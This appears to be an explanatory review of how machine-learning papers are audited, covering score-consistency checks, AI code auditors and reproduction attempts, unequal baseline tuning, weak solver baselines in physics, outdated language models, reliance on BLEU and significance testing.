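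### Checking whether the numbers are possible

A rater can tell from a paper that it reports recall and accuracy, but not whether the figures are right. Simple arithmetic can catch some errors by showing that the reported scores are inconsistent with each other, because many scores are calculated from the same four counts: true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives.

In the invented hospital test, with 150 readmissions among 1,500 stays, a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.45 imply 60 missed cases and about 110 false alarms. With about 170 errors, the accuracy would be between 88.5% and 88.8%, allowing for rounding. If the paper reported 92%, at least one of its numbers would be wrong.

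Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* to check 49 papers about defect prediction, which together contained 2,456 results. They found 262 inconsistent results and 1,479 that passed, and they couldn't check the other 715. The inconsistent results make up 10.7% of the total but 15% of those they could check. Sixteen papers had at least one inconsistent result, and seven ran many significance tests without fully correcting for them. One paper had both problems, so 22 of the 49 papers (45%) contained an error.

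Their own paper contains a small error of the kind that consistency checks are good at finding. They report that 22 of the 35 papers whose scores they could check contained errors, but their table puts three of those 22 among the 14 papers they couldn't check, so the correct figure is 19 of 35.

Fazekas and Kovács developed a broader set of consistency tests, available in the software package mlscorecheck. Destefanis and colleagues report that the pair applied their approach to 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing and found inconsistencies in about 30%. Highly cited papers aren't a random sample, so the rate may differ in the rest of that field.

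Averaging can make correct scores look impossible. With 150 readmissions, recall on one test must be a whole number divided by 150, so it could be 0.600 or 0.607 but not 0.603. An average over ten training runs could be 0.603. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) showed this using folds, the parts into which researchers divide a dataset so that each can serve once as test data. The checker flagged correct averages over the folds only when they told it to treat all the folds as one test. An auditor who misreads how researchers averaged their scores could wrongly accuse them of an error.

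Baygin and colleagues also separate inconsistent reports from reports that give too little information to assess. Without that distinction, a paper could look better by reporting fewer scores. Passing the check is only weak reassurance, because if a team tunes on its test data, the four counts will be too favorable but the scores calculated from them will still agree with one another. A failure isn't always serious, since a typing error can produce the same inconsistency as a faulty calculation.

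### Comparing papers with their code

Checking the code behind a paper takes much longer than reading the paper, so researchers have begun to use AI to do it. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, presents AuditOwl, which uses a language model to compare a paper's code with its claims. A separate pass then challenges each flagged problem to reduce false alarms. About half of the findings come with a small program that carries out the check.

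AuditOwl was run on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS 2025. It flagged 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with available code and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. It could find code that produced every traced result for only 8% of the papers.

Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between the paper and the code. AuditOwl also found technical bugs and serious methodological faults, but the total of 609 is not a count of badly run tests. The released code may not be what the authors ran, as the earlier cases of outdated uploads showed. The 13 papers without available code add nothing to the total, so a team can avoid this kind of scrutiny by releasing no code.

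Iversen and colleagues asked 11 machine-learning researchers to judge 120 of AuditOwl's findings, taken from 30 papers. The researchers considered 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. If the same held for all 609 findings, about 550 would be correct and worth raising. This is good evidence that AuditOwl rarely raises false alarms, but the researchers judged only problems it had flagged, so their judgments can't be used to estimate how many it missed.

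Estimating how many errors a checker misses requires papers with known errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how many such errors AI checkers catch in policy research. The first reasoning models caught around 30%, and in July 2026 the best model caught 99% on a set of single-error cases. A checker's miss rate therefore depends heavily on which model it uses, and it may be higher or lower for machine-learning code than for policy papers.

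*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), a Chinese news article, describes a checker based on GPT-5 that flagged at least one error in 99.2% of papers from leading AI venues, and an average of 4.7 per paper. Both figures are affected by false positives and missed errors, since about 83% of the checker's findings were correct and it missed roughly four in ten real errors. If those rates applied evenly, the average paper would have about 3.9 correctly flagged errors and 6.5 real ones (4.7 × 0.832 / 0.6). More than half of the flagged errors were in mathematics and formulas, so even the corrected average would be a poor measure of how well researchers tested their methods.

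### Running the experiments again

The most direct check is to rerun a paper's experiments and compare the results with its claims. SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, tried this in July 2026 with all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It downloaded the papers' code, models and data to run the experiments, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), another Chinese news article.

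The press accounts agree that SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight, but they disagree about how many papers these counts are drawn from. 机器之心 gives 105 papers with complete re-runs, although it also says only 104 had public code. 程 gives 92 papers with at least five claims that SAI could check.

| Denominator | Papers | More than 40% of claims reproduced | More than 80% of claims reproduced |
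|---|---|---|---|
| All papers chosen for talks | 168 | 20% | 5% |
| Complete re-runs, according to 机器之心 | 105 | 32% | 8% |
| At least five checkable claims, according to 程 | 92 | 37% | 9% |

The results look poor with any of these denominators, but the wording can make them look worse. 程 writes that 58 of the 92 papers could not be reproduced. Those are the papers for which SAI reproduced 40% of the claims or less, so some may have had several claims confirmed.

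How SAI treated the experiments it didn't finish matters even more. 机器之心 puts the median share of reproduced claims at 28% to 30%. Excluding experiments that SAI never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for raises the median to between 42% and 50%. The lower range effectively counts unchecked claims as not reproduced, much like counting "unclear" as "no".

Cost helps explain why so much remained unchecked, and it makes the papers that need the most computing the hardest to check independently. SAI estimated from Google's public cloud prices that fully re-running one of these papers would typically cost about $8,900. It would cost more than $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and nearly $2.2 million for one.

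Some of the failures clearly came from the papers or their materials. Four papers depended on models that are no longer available. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), but the released version trained 6.31%. Other failures may have been SAI's own, because the result of a re-run also depends on the skill of whoever attempts it.

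*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how large that problem could be. The researchers asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. They had confirmed that the code, data and trained model were all available for 34 of the papers. The best agent reproduced only 14 of those 34 results, or 41%.

Many of the failures in the whole experiment were the agents' fault. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote out the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used on average 29% of the computing time allowed, so most agents stopped with plenty left. Some of the results may have been impossible to reproduce, but stronger agents would probably do better, so a failed attempt by a single agent is weak evidence against a paper.

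Repeated attempts help separate the two explanations. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes a public challenge in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 ICML 2026 papers. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 of the papers, or 11%. Conflicts were possible only for papers that more than one team had tried, so the rate among those papers was at least 11% and probably higher.

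## How papers choose and tune baselines

Whether a paper's comparison is fair depends on which baselines the authors chose and how much work they put into tuning them. Someone can reproduce every score in the paper without learning whether the comparison was fair.

A fair baseline is relevant, current and well tuned. It is a method that people would otherwise use for the task, it is among the best available when the authors run their experiments, and the authors tune it with the same effort as their own method. The hospital team could fall short of this in four ways:

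| Fault | What the hospital team might do |
|---|---|
| Missing baseline | Leave out a simple statistical model that a hospital could easily use instead |
| Outdated baseline | Compare the new classifier with one from ten years ago, though better ones exist |
| Under-tuned baseline | Try 50 settings for the new classifier and run the old one with its defaults |
| Score copied from a different setup | Take the old classifier's F1 score from a paper that used other patients |

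A paper can have several of these faults at once, since a copied score is often also old. But copying isn't always a fault. If both papers used the same data, inputs and metric, the original authors' score may be more reliable than a hasty re-run.

### The arithmetic of unequal tuning

Suppose the two classifiers are equally good, and changing the settings moves either one's score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The team tries 50 settings for the new classifier and keeps the best, but runs the old one with a single default. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and each setting is an independent draw from it, the expected score of the best of n settings is:

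E[best of n] = μ + σ × ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here μ is the average score across settings and σ is the standard deviation. φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x, and the integral runs over all values of x. The formula holds because the best of n scores is below x only if all n are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this probability gives the probability density of the best score, n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹.

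| Settings tried | Expected gain over a single setting, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

The best of the new classifier's 50 scores is about 2.2 points higher on average than the old classifier's single score, although the new classifier is no better. It is higher 98% of the time, because the old classifier's score has only a 1 in 51 chance of being the highest of the 51. Trying ten settings for the old classifier would cut the average lead to 0.7 points, but the new one would still score higher five times out of six.

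A clean test set doesn't remove this advantage. In this example the chosen setting really is better than the default, so its lead persists on fresh data. Running more seeds doesn't help either, because it only narrows the confidence interval around an unfair comparison.

The calculation probably overstates the advantage in many real papers. Defaults are rarely chosen at random. If the old classifier's default were already one standard deviation better than average, the expected lead would fall to about 1.2 points. Real scores also tend to level off as a search goes on.

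*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tried 200 settings for each pairing of an algorithm and a dataset. On continuous-control tasks, such as moving the joints of a simulated robot, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a team could find good settings for every algorithm and still be wrong about which is best.

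The researchers suggest 25 to 50 settings as a practical compromise. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022), a set of guidelines for testing recommender systems, recommends at least 40 for Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next setting.

### What authors disclose about tuning

In *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked researchers with papers at these two leading conferences how they ran their experiments. The response rates were 35.6% for NeurIPS and 48.6% for ICLR. According to Varoquaux's summary of the results, the vast majority of papers with experiments used tuned models, and most also used tuned baselines. There were typically about four baselines per paper. Almost half of those who tuned did it by hand, and a typical search involved fewer than 50 training runs.

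These answers are evidence against the idea that researchers usually leave baselines untuned. But more than half of the authors didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually careful. Even a tuned baseline may have been tuned less than the new method. In the invented example, trying five settings for the old classifier and 50 for the new one would still give the new one an average lead of 1.1 points. Equal effort is especially hard to verify when tuning is manual, because researchers usually know their own method best and may find good settings for it faster.

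Published papers often give too little information for readers to check the tuning. In *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024) audited 56 papers from leading software-engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022. They searched the text and any linked code for details of how each paper tuned its new model and the baselines.

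| What the paper or its code disclosed | New model | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Any discussion of tuning | 73% | 22% |
| The range of settings searched | 25% | 6% |
| The best settings found | 7% | 0% |

Although 94% of papers gave no search ranges for their baselines, 75% gave none for their own model either, so much of the omission reflects poor documentation in general. The first row is better evidence of unequal treatment, because many papers mentioned tuning for their own model but not for the baselines.

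Even so, a paper's silence about tuning doesn't prove that its authors failed to tune a baseline. They may have used settings that the baseline's creators had already tuned, or followed the same procedure for every model and described it only once. Mukhtar and colleagues concede that they can't know what the authors did, but they find it surprising that a team would spend days or weeks of computing on its baselines and not mention it. That seems reasonable, but it is a better reason to suspect the literature as a whole than to judge any one paper. The audit can show that most readers couldn't check whether the comparison was fair.

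Of the 36 papers with a working code repository, 75% left out the code for the baselines, and only about 14% included the code for tuning.

Some authors do tune their baselines. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reproduced baselines from 20 scientific benchmarks to see whether AI agents could improve on them. The original authors had tuned ten of the 20, seven through an explicit search and three through other choices made with validation data or a similar criterion. The other ten had fixed settings. The sample is small, and authors who introduce a benchmark often have less reason to favour one method than authors who have invented one, but the result suggests that under-tuning is far from universal.

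### Scores below those already published

Comparing a baseline's score with earlier results avoids guessing what the authors did. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) makes this comparison for research on graphs, which are networks of linked items such as papers that cite one another. A language model extracted 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Ritzert then looked for results for which an earlier paper had reported a significantly better score with the same method on the same dataset.

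At least one baseline result was too low in 67.1% of the papers, but only 16.8% of the individual results that could be compared were too low. The figures differ because a paper is counted if it has even one low score. If each result independently had a 16.8% chance of being too low, a paper with six comparable results would have about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one. Most papers therefore seem to include a questionable baseline, even though most baselines pass this test.

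The differences were often large. Ritzert measured how much the gap between a low-scoring method and the best known score on the dataset would shrink if the method's better published score replaced the one in the paper. For example, if one paper reports 70 points for a baseline, another reports 76 and the record is 80, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, a reduction of 60%. The gap shrank by at least half in 38.5% of the cases.

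The paper that introduced the Peptides-struct dataset reported a low score for the graph convolutional network (GCN), a simple and widely used method. A later re-test, co-authored by Ritzert, found that a GCN could reach the top of the table. The low original score had made the gains from transformers, a more elaborate type of network, look larger than they were.

Some of Ritzert's choices inflate the counts. Ritzert treated any difference as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation, and did not correct for making thousands of comparisons. Looking for the best earlier score creates another bias, because the highest of many published scores is partly due to luck. Even if ten papers ran a baseline equally well, their highest score would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. On the other hand, the extraction system found only 64% of the eligible results in a check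 of ten papers, so it must have missed some better scores.

A more basic objection is that the better score may come from a different setup. Ritzert's system required the same task and metric, but it grouped results under names such as "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)". Two methods with the same name can differ in their inputs or structure, and Ritzert acknowledges that some incompatible results may have been included.

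Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, found that one paper reported a score of 94.23% for a method called GraphGPT on a dataset of medical papers, while another reported 81.76% on the same data split. The papers don't establish that both teams used the same configuration, so the 12.5-point gap doesn't show that either team made a mistake. A low score is therefore weak evidence of poor tuning unless the setups match.

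Ritzert found fewer low scores on a group of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard. Authors who can easily look up the best result may take more care to match it. Or the leaderboard may encourage everyone to use the same setup, which would reduce false mismatches.

The same question about setups arises when the baseline is an earlier version of the model. Researchers using reinforcement learning train a language model by rewarding some of its answers, then compare its scores before and after training. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers of this kind with those in the model developers' releases or a separate standardised evaluation.

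In most of the seven papers, the models' scores before training were significantly lower than those others had measured for the same models. In several, even the trained model scored below what others had measured for the untrained one. Chandak and colleagues point to ordinary test settings, such as the wording of the prompt, the limit on answer length, and how a program extracts the final answer. If a model loses points for badly formatted answers, training can raise its score by teaching it the format without improving its reasoning.

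*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, attracted attention because random rewards seemed to improve a model's mathematics. It reported a gain of 21.4 points on a set of 500 problems, from a starting score of about 49%. The standardised evaluation found a starting score of 64.3%, which would reduce the gain to about 6 points.

That smaller figure isn't a fair estimate of the true gain because it compares scores from two different setups, and a better setup might have raised the trained model's score too. To find the true gain, someone has to test both versions in the same way. Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release their trained models and the models' individual answers so that others can do this. Without such a test, the outside figures are good reason to doubt the claimed improvements, but they don't show that the training had no effect.

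Copied scores make these mismatches harder to spot. Podstawski compared the results table for a method called KCoT with one from an earlier paper and found that all 32 baseline scores in one block were identical. The KCoT team wrote that they had adopted the earlier paper's settings, but Podstawski found no statement that the scores themselves came from it. The comparison could still be fair if the settings matched, as they may well have. But a reader who thought the KCoT team had run all the methods itself would have trusted the table too much. Machine-translation researchers also copy scores.

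### Testing the alternatives that authors left out

Running a missing baseline on the same data is the surest way to find out whether it matters. Podstawski did this for GraphLLM methods, which use a large language model to classify texts linked in a network. Podstawski ran four baselines that need little compute on 24 tasks from three recent studies, using the studies' original data splits or close reconstructions. Podstawski tried 50 settings for each baseline and chose among them using only validation data.

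Correct & Smooth was the best of the four. It first predicts each text's category from the words in it, then adjusts the predictions using the known categories of neighbouring texts. Its median score was 2.3 points below that of the best language-model method in the study, and it was within 3 points or ahead on 15 of the 24 tasks.

The language models still scored higher on most tasks. Correct & Smooth was ahead on only two, and the language-model method was significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where a test was possible. On data from Reddit, the language models led by more than 10 points. The comparison somewhat favored them, because Podstawski used the highest score that each study reported for any such method. The results don't suggest that the published gains were illusory, but they do suggest that many may be too small to justify the much greater computation a language model requires.

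On an older dataset called Cornell, Ritzert found that in 57.3% of papers, no graph method matched the best known score of a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network that ignores the graph's links. Ritzert used the best score from any date, including scores published after the papers, so not all of those authors can fairly be blamed. Still, a dataset is a poor test of graph learning if a model that ignores the graph can outperform those that use it.

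AI systems that write research papers make similar omissions. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes an AI-written paper on data cleaning that neither cited nor tested ShapleyPipe, an existing method very similar to its own. Many of the AI-written papers compared their methods mainly with older or easier baselines.

### Speed claims in physics

Weak baselines seem especially common in research that uses machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe things like the flow of air over a wing. Conventional programs, called solvers, can already approximate the solutions. Researchers hope that a trained network will be faster, which makes the conventional solver the natural baseline.

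McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A conventional solver can run much faster if it uses a coarser spatial grid and accepts a less accurate answer. Comparing a fast, rough neural network with a slow, precise solver could therefore make the network look good even if the solver would be faster at the same accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim point out that, without this rule, a solver on a coarse grid could count as many times faster than the same solver on a fine grid.

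The second rule is to use an efficient solver for the equation in question. This takes specialist knowledge, because the best solver for one equation may be slow on another.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the speeds of a network and a conventional solver on fluid-related equations. In 76 of them, the authors claimed that the network was better. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 were fair. Around 40 broke the rule that the methods be compared at equal accuracy, 25 broke the rule that the solver be efficient, and a few broke both.

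Other specialists might disagree with some of the two researchers' judgements, but the researchers counted a rule as satisfied whenever they were unsure. Some cases are also hard to defend. Three articles included a comparison with a stronger baseline in the body or appendix but used a weaker one in the abstract. Articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten articles with stronger baselines. In seven of the ten, the conventional solver beat the network:

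| Article | Original claim for the network | With a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, the most cited | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Lu and colleagues | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Tang and colleagues | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The articles selected were mostly highly cited and covered fairly simple problems, so seven out of ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. These cases do show that a weak baseline can reverse a paper's result, including in influential work.

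The problem may be less common in neighbouring fields. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) applied similar rules to research on designing the best shape for a part, such as a light but stiff bracket. Only 8 of 28 speed claims (29%, 95% interval 13% to 49%) broke a rule, all by comparing methods at unequal quality.

None of the 28 shape-design papers failed the rule on efficient solvers, but the researchers often couldn't tell from the text how efficient the solver was. The two fields can therefore be compared fairly only on the rule requiring equal accuracy or quality, which a little over half of the fluids papers and 29% of the shape-design papers failed. The remaining difference could be real, though the shape-design sample is small.

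### Studies of outdated models

New language models appear so often that a study can be out of date by the time it is published. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that tested language models on tasks in areas such as medicine, law, education and coding. Many of these papers evaluate an existing model rather than propose a new method, so the outdated system is usually the subject of the study, not its baseline. The problem is similar to that of an outdated baseline, because in both cases an old system is a poor substitute for current ones.

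They measured the distance between each paper's model and the best one publicly available when the paper's authors ran their tests. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. Where a paper tested several models, they normally used the strongest. Among the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate the distance, the median was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The distance grew by about 4 points a year.

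The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text stated when the authors had tested the model. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, while assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful authors, but their lower median suggests that the headline figure could be a considerable overestimate.

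Researchers can have good reason to test an older model. A hospital may want to know about the model it already uses, and a researcher may be unable to afford the newest one. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that they don't know whether newer models would have changed any particular result. An old model becomes a problem mainly when researchers use it to draw conclusions about AI in general, which Gringras and Salahshoor estimate happens in 52.5% of abstracts.

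They also counted papers whose model was at least 12 points behind, whose authors used or reported the model's settings inadequately, and whose abstract drew a conclusion about AI in general without a comparison with human performance. Among papers in fields where they expected such a comparison, 8.9% had all three problems.

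## How papers choose metrics and report uncertainty

A comparison with a fair baseline can still mislead if the metric misses the errors that matter, or if the difference between two scores is small enough to be due to chance. Auditors have found both problems in the same fields, and sometimes in the same papers.

### A 99% accurate alarm

Suppose a program watches a computer network for attacks, and 100 attacks occur among 10,000 harmless events. The program detects 99% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless events:

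| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless events | 100 | 9,900 |

Its accuracy is 9,999/10,100, or 99%, but its precision (the share of alarms that are real) is only 99/199, or about 50%. Staff who investigate every alarm would spend about half their effort on false alarms.

Precision has a weakness of its own, because it depends on how common attacks are. If r is the share of events that are attacks, d is the share of attacks detected and f is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, then:

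precision = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

This program's precision would be 99% with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, but 9% with only 10 attacks among 10,000 harmless events. A team that tests on a balanced dataset could therefore report excellent precision for a program that would be nearly useless on a real network. Readers need to know what share of the test events are attacks and whether that share is similar in real use.

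### How translation researchers came to rely on BLEU

Translation is harder to score than the network example, where each event is either an attack or it isn't, because most sentences have many good translations. Since 2002, researchers have mostly used BLEU, a metric that compares a program's output with a translation written by a person. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), BLEU spread because it works for any language, is easy to calculate and lets researchers compare systems across papers.

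BLEU measures how many of the program's words also appear in the human translation, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The formula is:

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word runs that match, and so on, with counts summed over the whole test set. The factor b lowers the score if the output is shorter than the human translation. A word can match only as many times as it appears in the human translation, so a program can't raise its score by repeating "the".

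BLEU only matches words, so it can miss large differences in meaning. Suppose the human translation is "the patient went home on Tuesday". One program writes "the patient returned home on Tuesday" and another writes "the patient left home on Tuesday". Both match five of the six words, three of the five two-word sequences and one of the four three-word sequences, so they get the same credit, although the second means that the patient went away from home.

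Researchers had a significance test for differences in BLEU scores by 2004 and knew about BLEU's limits by 2006. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined how later papers evaluated translation systems. They searched the main language-processing conferences from 2010 to 2020 for papers with "MT" or "translation" in the title and kept the 769 that compared at least two translation systems.

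For each paper, they recorded the metrics and whether people had also judged the translations. They noted whether the authors had tested the difference in scores for significance, copied scores from earlier papers, or used a standard tool for calculating BLEU. Where scores had been copied, they also checked whether the systems had used the same data.

BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% used no other metric and no human judges. That share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they said were better than BLEU. Translation papers at these conferences never used 89% of those metrics, apart from the papers that introduced them.

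Marie and colleagues accept BLEU as a valid metric when researchers use it properly, but they advise supplementing or replacing it with a better metric or human ratings. They illustrate the risk of relying on BLEU alone with systems from a 2020 translation competition. For Japanese to English, NiuTrans scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than a system from Tohoku, a statistically significant difference. On chrF, a metric that matches runs of characters, Tohoku scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Human judges ranked Tohoku first, so a significance test on BLEU alone would have made readers more confident in the wrong system.

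### Fewer tests and more copied scores

Significance testing became less common during the decade. It peaked in 2011, when 65% of the papers included a test, and fell sharply after 2016. Most authors relied instead on the size of the difference between BLEU scores.

Marie and colleagues showed that the size of a score difference alone is a poor guide. They replaced the last sentence of Tohoku's output with a single word repeated 10,000 times, as a faulty program might produce. The BLEU score fell from 25.5 to 18.7, which most readers would consider an enormous drop, but the difference was not statistically significant.

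That result makes sense because the test is a bootstrap. About 37% of its random redraws leave out the altered sentence, and in those the two versions tie. The test correctly treats a difference that depends on one sentence as fragile.

Copying scores from earlier papers was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers did it in 2019 and 2020. Comparing copied scores is risky because BLEU depends on how researchers prepare the text. Putting everything in lower case raised Tohoku's score from 25.5 to 26.9, and splitting words and punctuation more aggressively, another common treatment, raised it to 27.8. That 2.3-point gain, on the same translations, was about twice NiuTrans's lead over Tohoku. Copying also rules out the usual significance test, which requires the translations themselves.

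Matt Post released SacreBLEU in 2018 to solve part of this problem. It prepares the text in a standard way and produces a signature that records the settings, so that scores with the same signature are comparable. Authors adopted it only gradually. Even in 2020, some compared scores copied from other papers without using it, and others compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other tools.

SacreBLEU doesn't make scores comparable when the systems were trained on different data. Marie and colleagues trained their own systems to measure how much routine data preparation affects scores. Lowering the maximum length of training sentences from 120 word fragments to 60 reduced the English-to-German BLEU score from 30.9 to 26.6. They consider this kind of filtering so common that authors rarely describe it.

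In 2019 and 2020, 38.5% of papers claimed that a method was better after comparing systems whose data weren't identical. The check covered only the nearly 40% of papers that copied scores, so almost all of those papers seem to have had this problem.

Many papers had several faults at once, and 38 of the 218 papers from 2019 and 2020 (17.4%) had all five: their authors used only BLEU, copied scores, didn't use SacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems that used different data. Readers of such a paper have very little reason to believe that its method caused the reported improvement, though the method may still be better.

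The audit's coding was fairly generous. A paper got credit for a practice if its authors had followed it in at least one comparison, and nobody judged how well they had done it. But authors who ran a test without mentioning it counted as not having run one. Marie and colleagues also noticed some improvement over the decade, as papers had begun to use stronger baselines.

Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, counted metrics in 345 translation papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU appeared in 341 of them, but only 36 used COMET, a neural network that scores translations and agrees with human judges better than BLEU does. 183 papers (53%) mentioned SacreBLEU, and at least 40 (12%) used a bootstrap significance test.

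The counts by Cavalin and colleagues seem more reliable than their main result, that BLEU works much better if researchers score each sentence separately and average the scores. For each of 492 sets of translations, they calculated the ordinary BLEU score and the average BLEU score over 1,000 random resamples of the set. These two scores should be almost identical, but their correlation was only 0.53. The program may have calculated one of them wrongly, for instance by scoring just one sentence from each set.

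### Metrics without reasons

Other research on text generation, such as summarisation and dialogue, also relies heavily on word-matching metrics. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 papers from two conferences in 2023, of which 102 tested a system that generates text. Metrics appeared under 283 different names in those papers. BLEU was the most common, followed by ROUGE, a similar metric popular in summarisation.

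For each use of a metric, the survey recorded whether authors gave a reason for choosing it. They gave none in 76.9% of cases, and in another 10.3% the reason was that earlier papers had used the same metric. In just five of the more than 600 cases, they pointed to evidence that the metric agrees with human judgements. In about 12%, they gave another reason, such as wanting to measure how varied the text was.

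When a paper uses a metric for something it wasn't designed to measure, or reports six metrics that disagree, readers have to guess the reason if the paper doesn't give one. A metric can still be suitable without a stated reason, and most readers of a summarisation paper know what ROUGE is for.

Five years after SacreBLEU came out, about 64% of the papers that used BLEU didn't specify which implementation. This figure is rather uncertain. When six of the researchers coded the same four papers, their agreement on implementation details was only 0.44, where 1 is perfect. They clarified the definition afterwards but don't report checking agreement again.

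Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract similar information from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appeared in 87.4% of the translation-only papers, and COMET was the second most common metric in them from 2022 onward. The lower figure for BLEU could reflect a change in practice or a different way of selecting papers.

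The biggest change was the growing use of language models as judges, which rate a text or choose the better of two. Fewer than 1% of papers used them before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, slightly more than the 43% that used human judges.

A model judge is a new measuring instrument, so researchers should check its judgments against human ones. Of the 679 papers that used a model judge, 254 (37.4%) did so, which is still a poor record. Yang and colleagues stress a lower figure, fewer than 8%, but it includes thousands of papers that didn't use a model judge.

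Model judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the typical correlation was around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. Validating a judge on overall quality therefore doesn't show that it also measures fluency.

### Is a two-point difference real?

Suppose one model answers 80% of 500 test questions correctly and another answers 82%. The 500 questions are a sample of all the questions that the researchers might have asked, and a different sample would have given different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from sample to sample. If the two models had answered separate random samples, the standard error of the difference would be:

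√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.82 × 0.18/500) = 0.025

The 2-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.5 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.9 to 6.9 points, so the second model could easily be worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, the researchers would need about 6,000 questions for each model.

Usually both models answer the same 500 questions, which can make the comparison much more precise. Hard questions pull both scores down and easy ones push both up, so this source of luck partly cancels out. What matters is the number of questions on which only one model is right. If the second model alone is right on b questions and the first alone is right on c, the standard error of the difference is:

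√(b + c − (b − c)²/500) / 500

In each row below, the second model gets ten more questions right overall:

| Only the second model right | Only the first model right | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 72 | 2.5 | −2.9 to 6.9 |
| 60 | 50 | 2.1 | −2.1 to 6.1 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.4 | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 3.7 |

The top row shows what one would expect if the models' successes were unrelated, in which case pairing the questions does not help. In the bottom row, the models agree on 480 of the 500 questions, and the same 2-point lead is statistically significant. Two versions of one model often agree this closely, so a paired test can detect a difference between them that an unpaired test would miss.

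If a paper reports only the scores 80% and 82%, readers can't tell which row applies. They need each model's result on every question, or an interval that the authors calculated from those results. Free software, such as the package in *evalci* (2026), can calculate the interval from a table of results by question. Researchers disagree about which significance test to use, but any paired test needs the results on each question.

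### Chance in training

An interval based only on the test questions leaves out the randomness in training, which matters if a paper claims that a training method is better.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated one training recipe, changing only the seed. The variation between runs was about twice what the usual error bar covers. A paper with one run per method could therefore report a correctly calculated interval and still omit the larger source of uncertainty.

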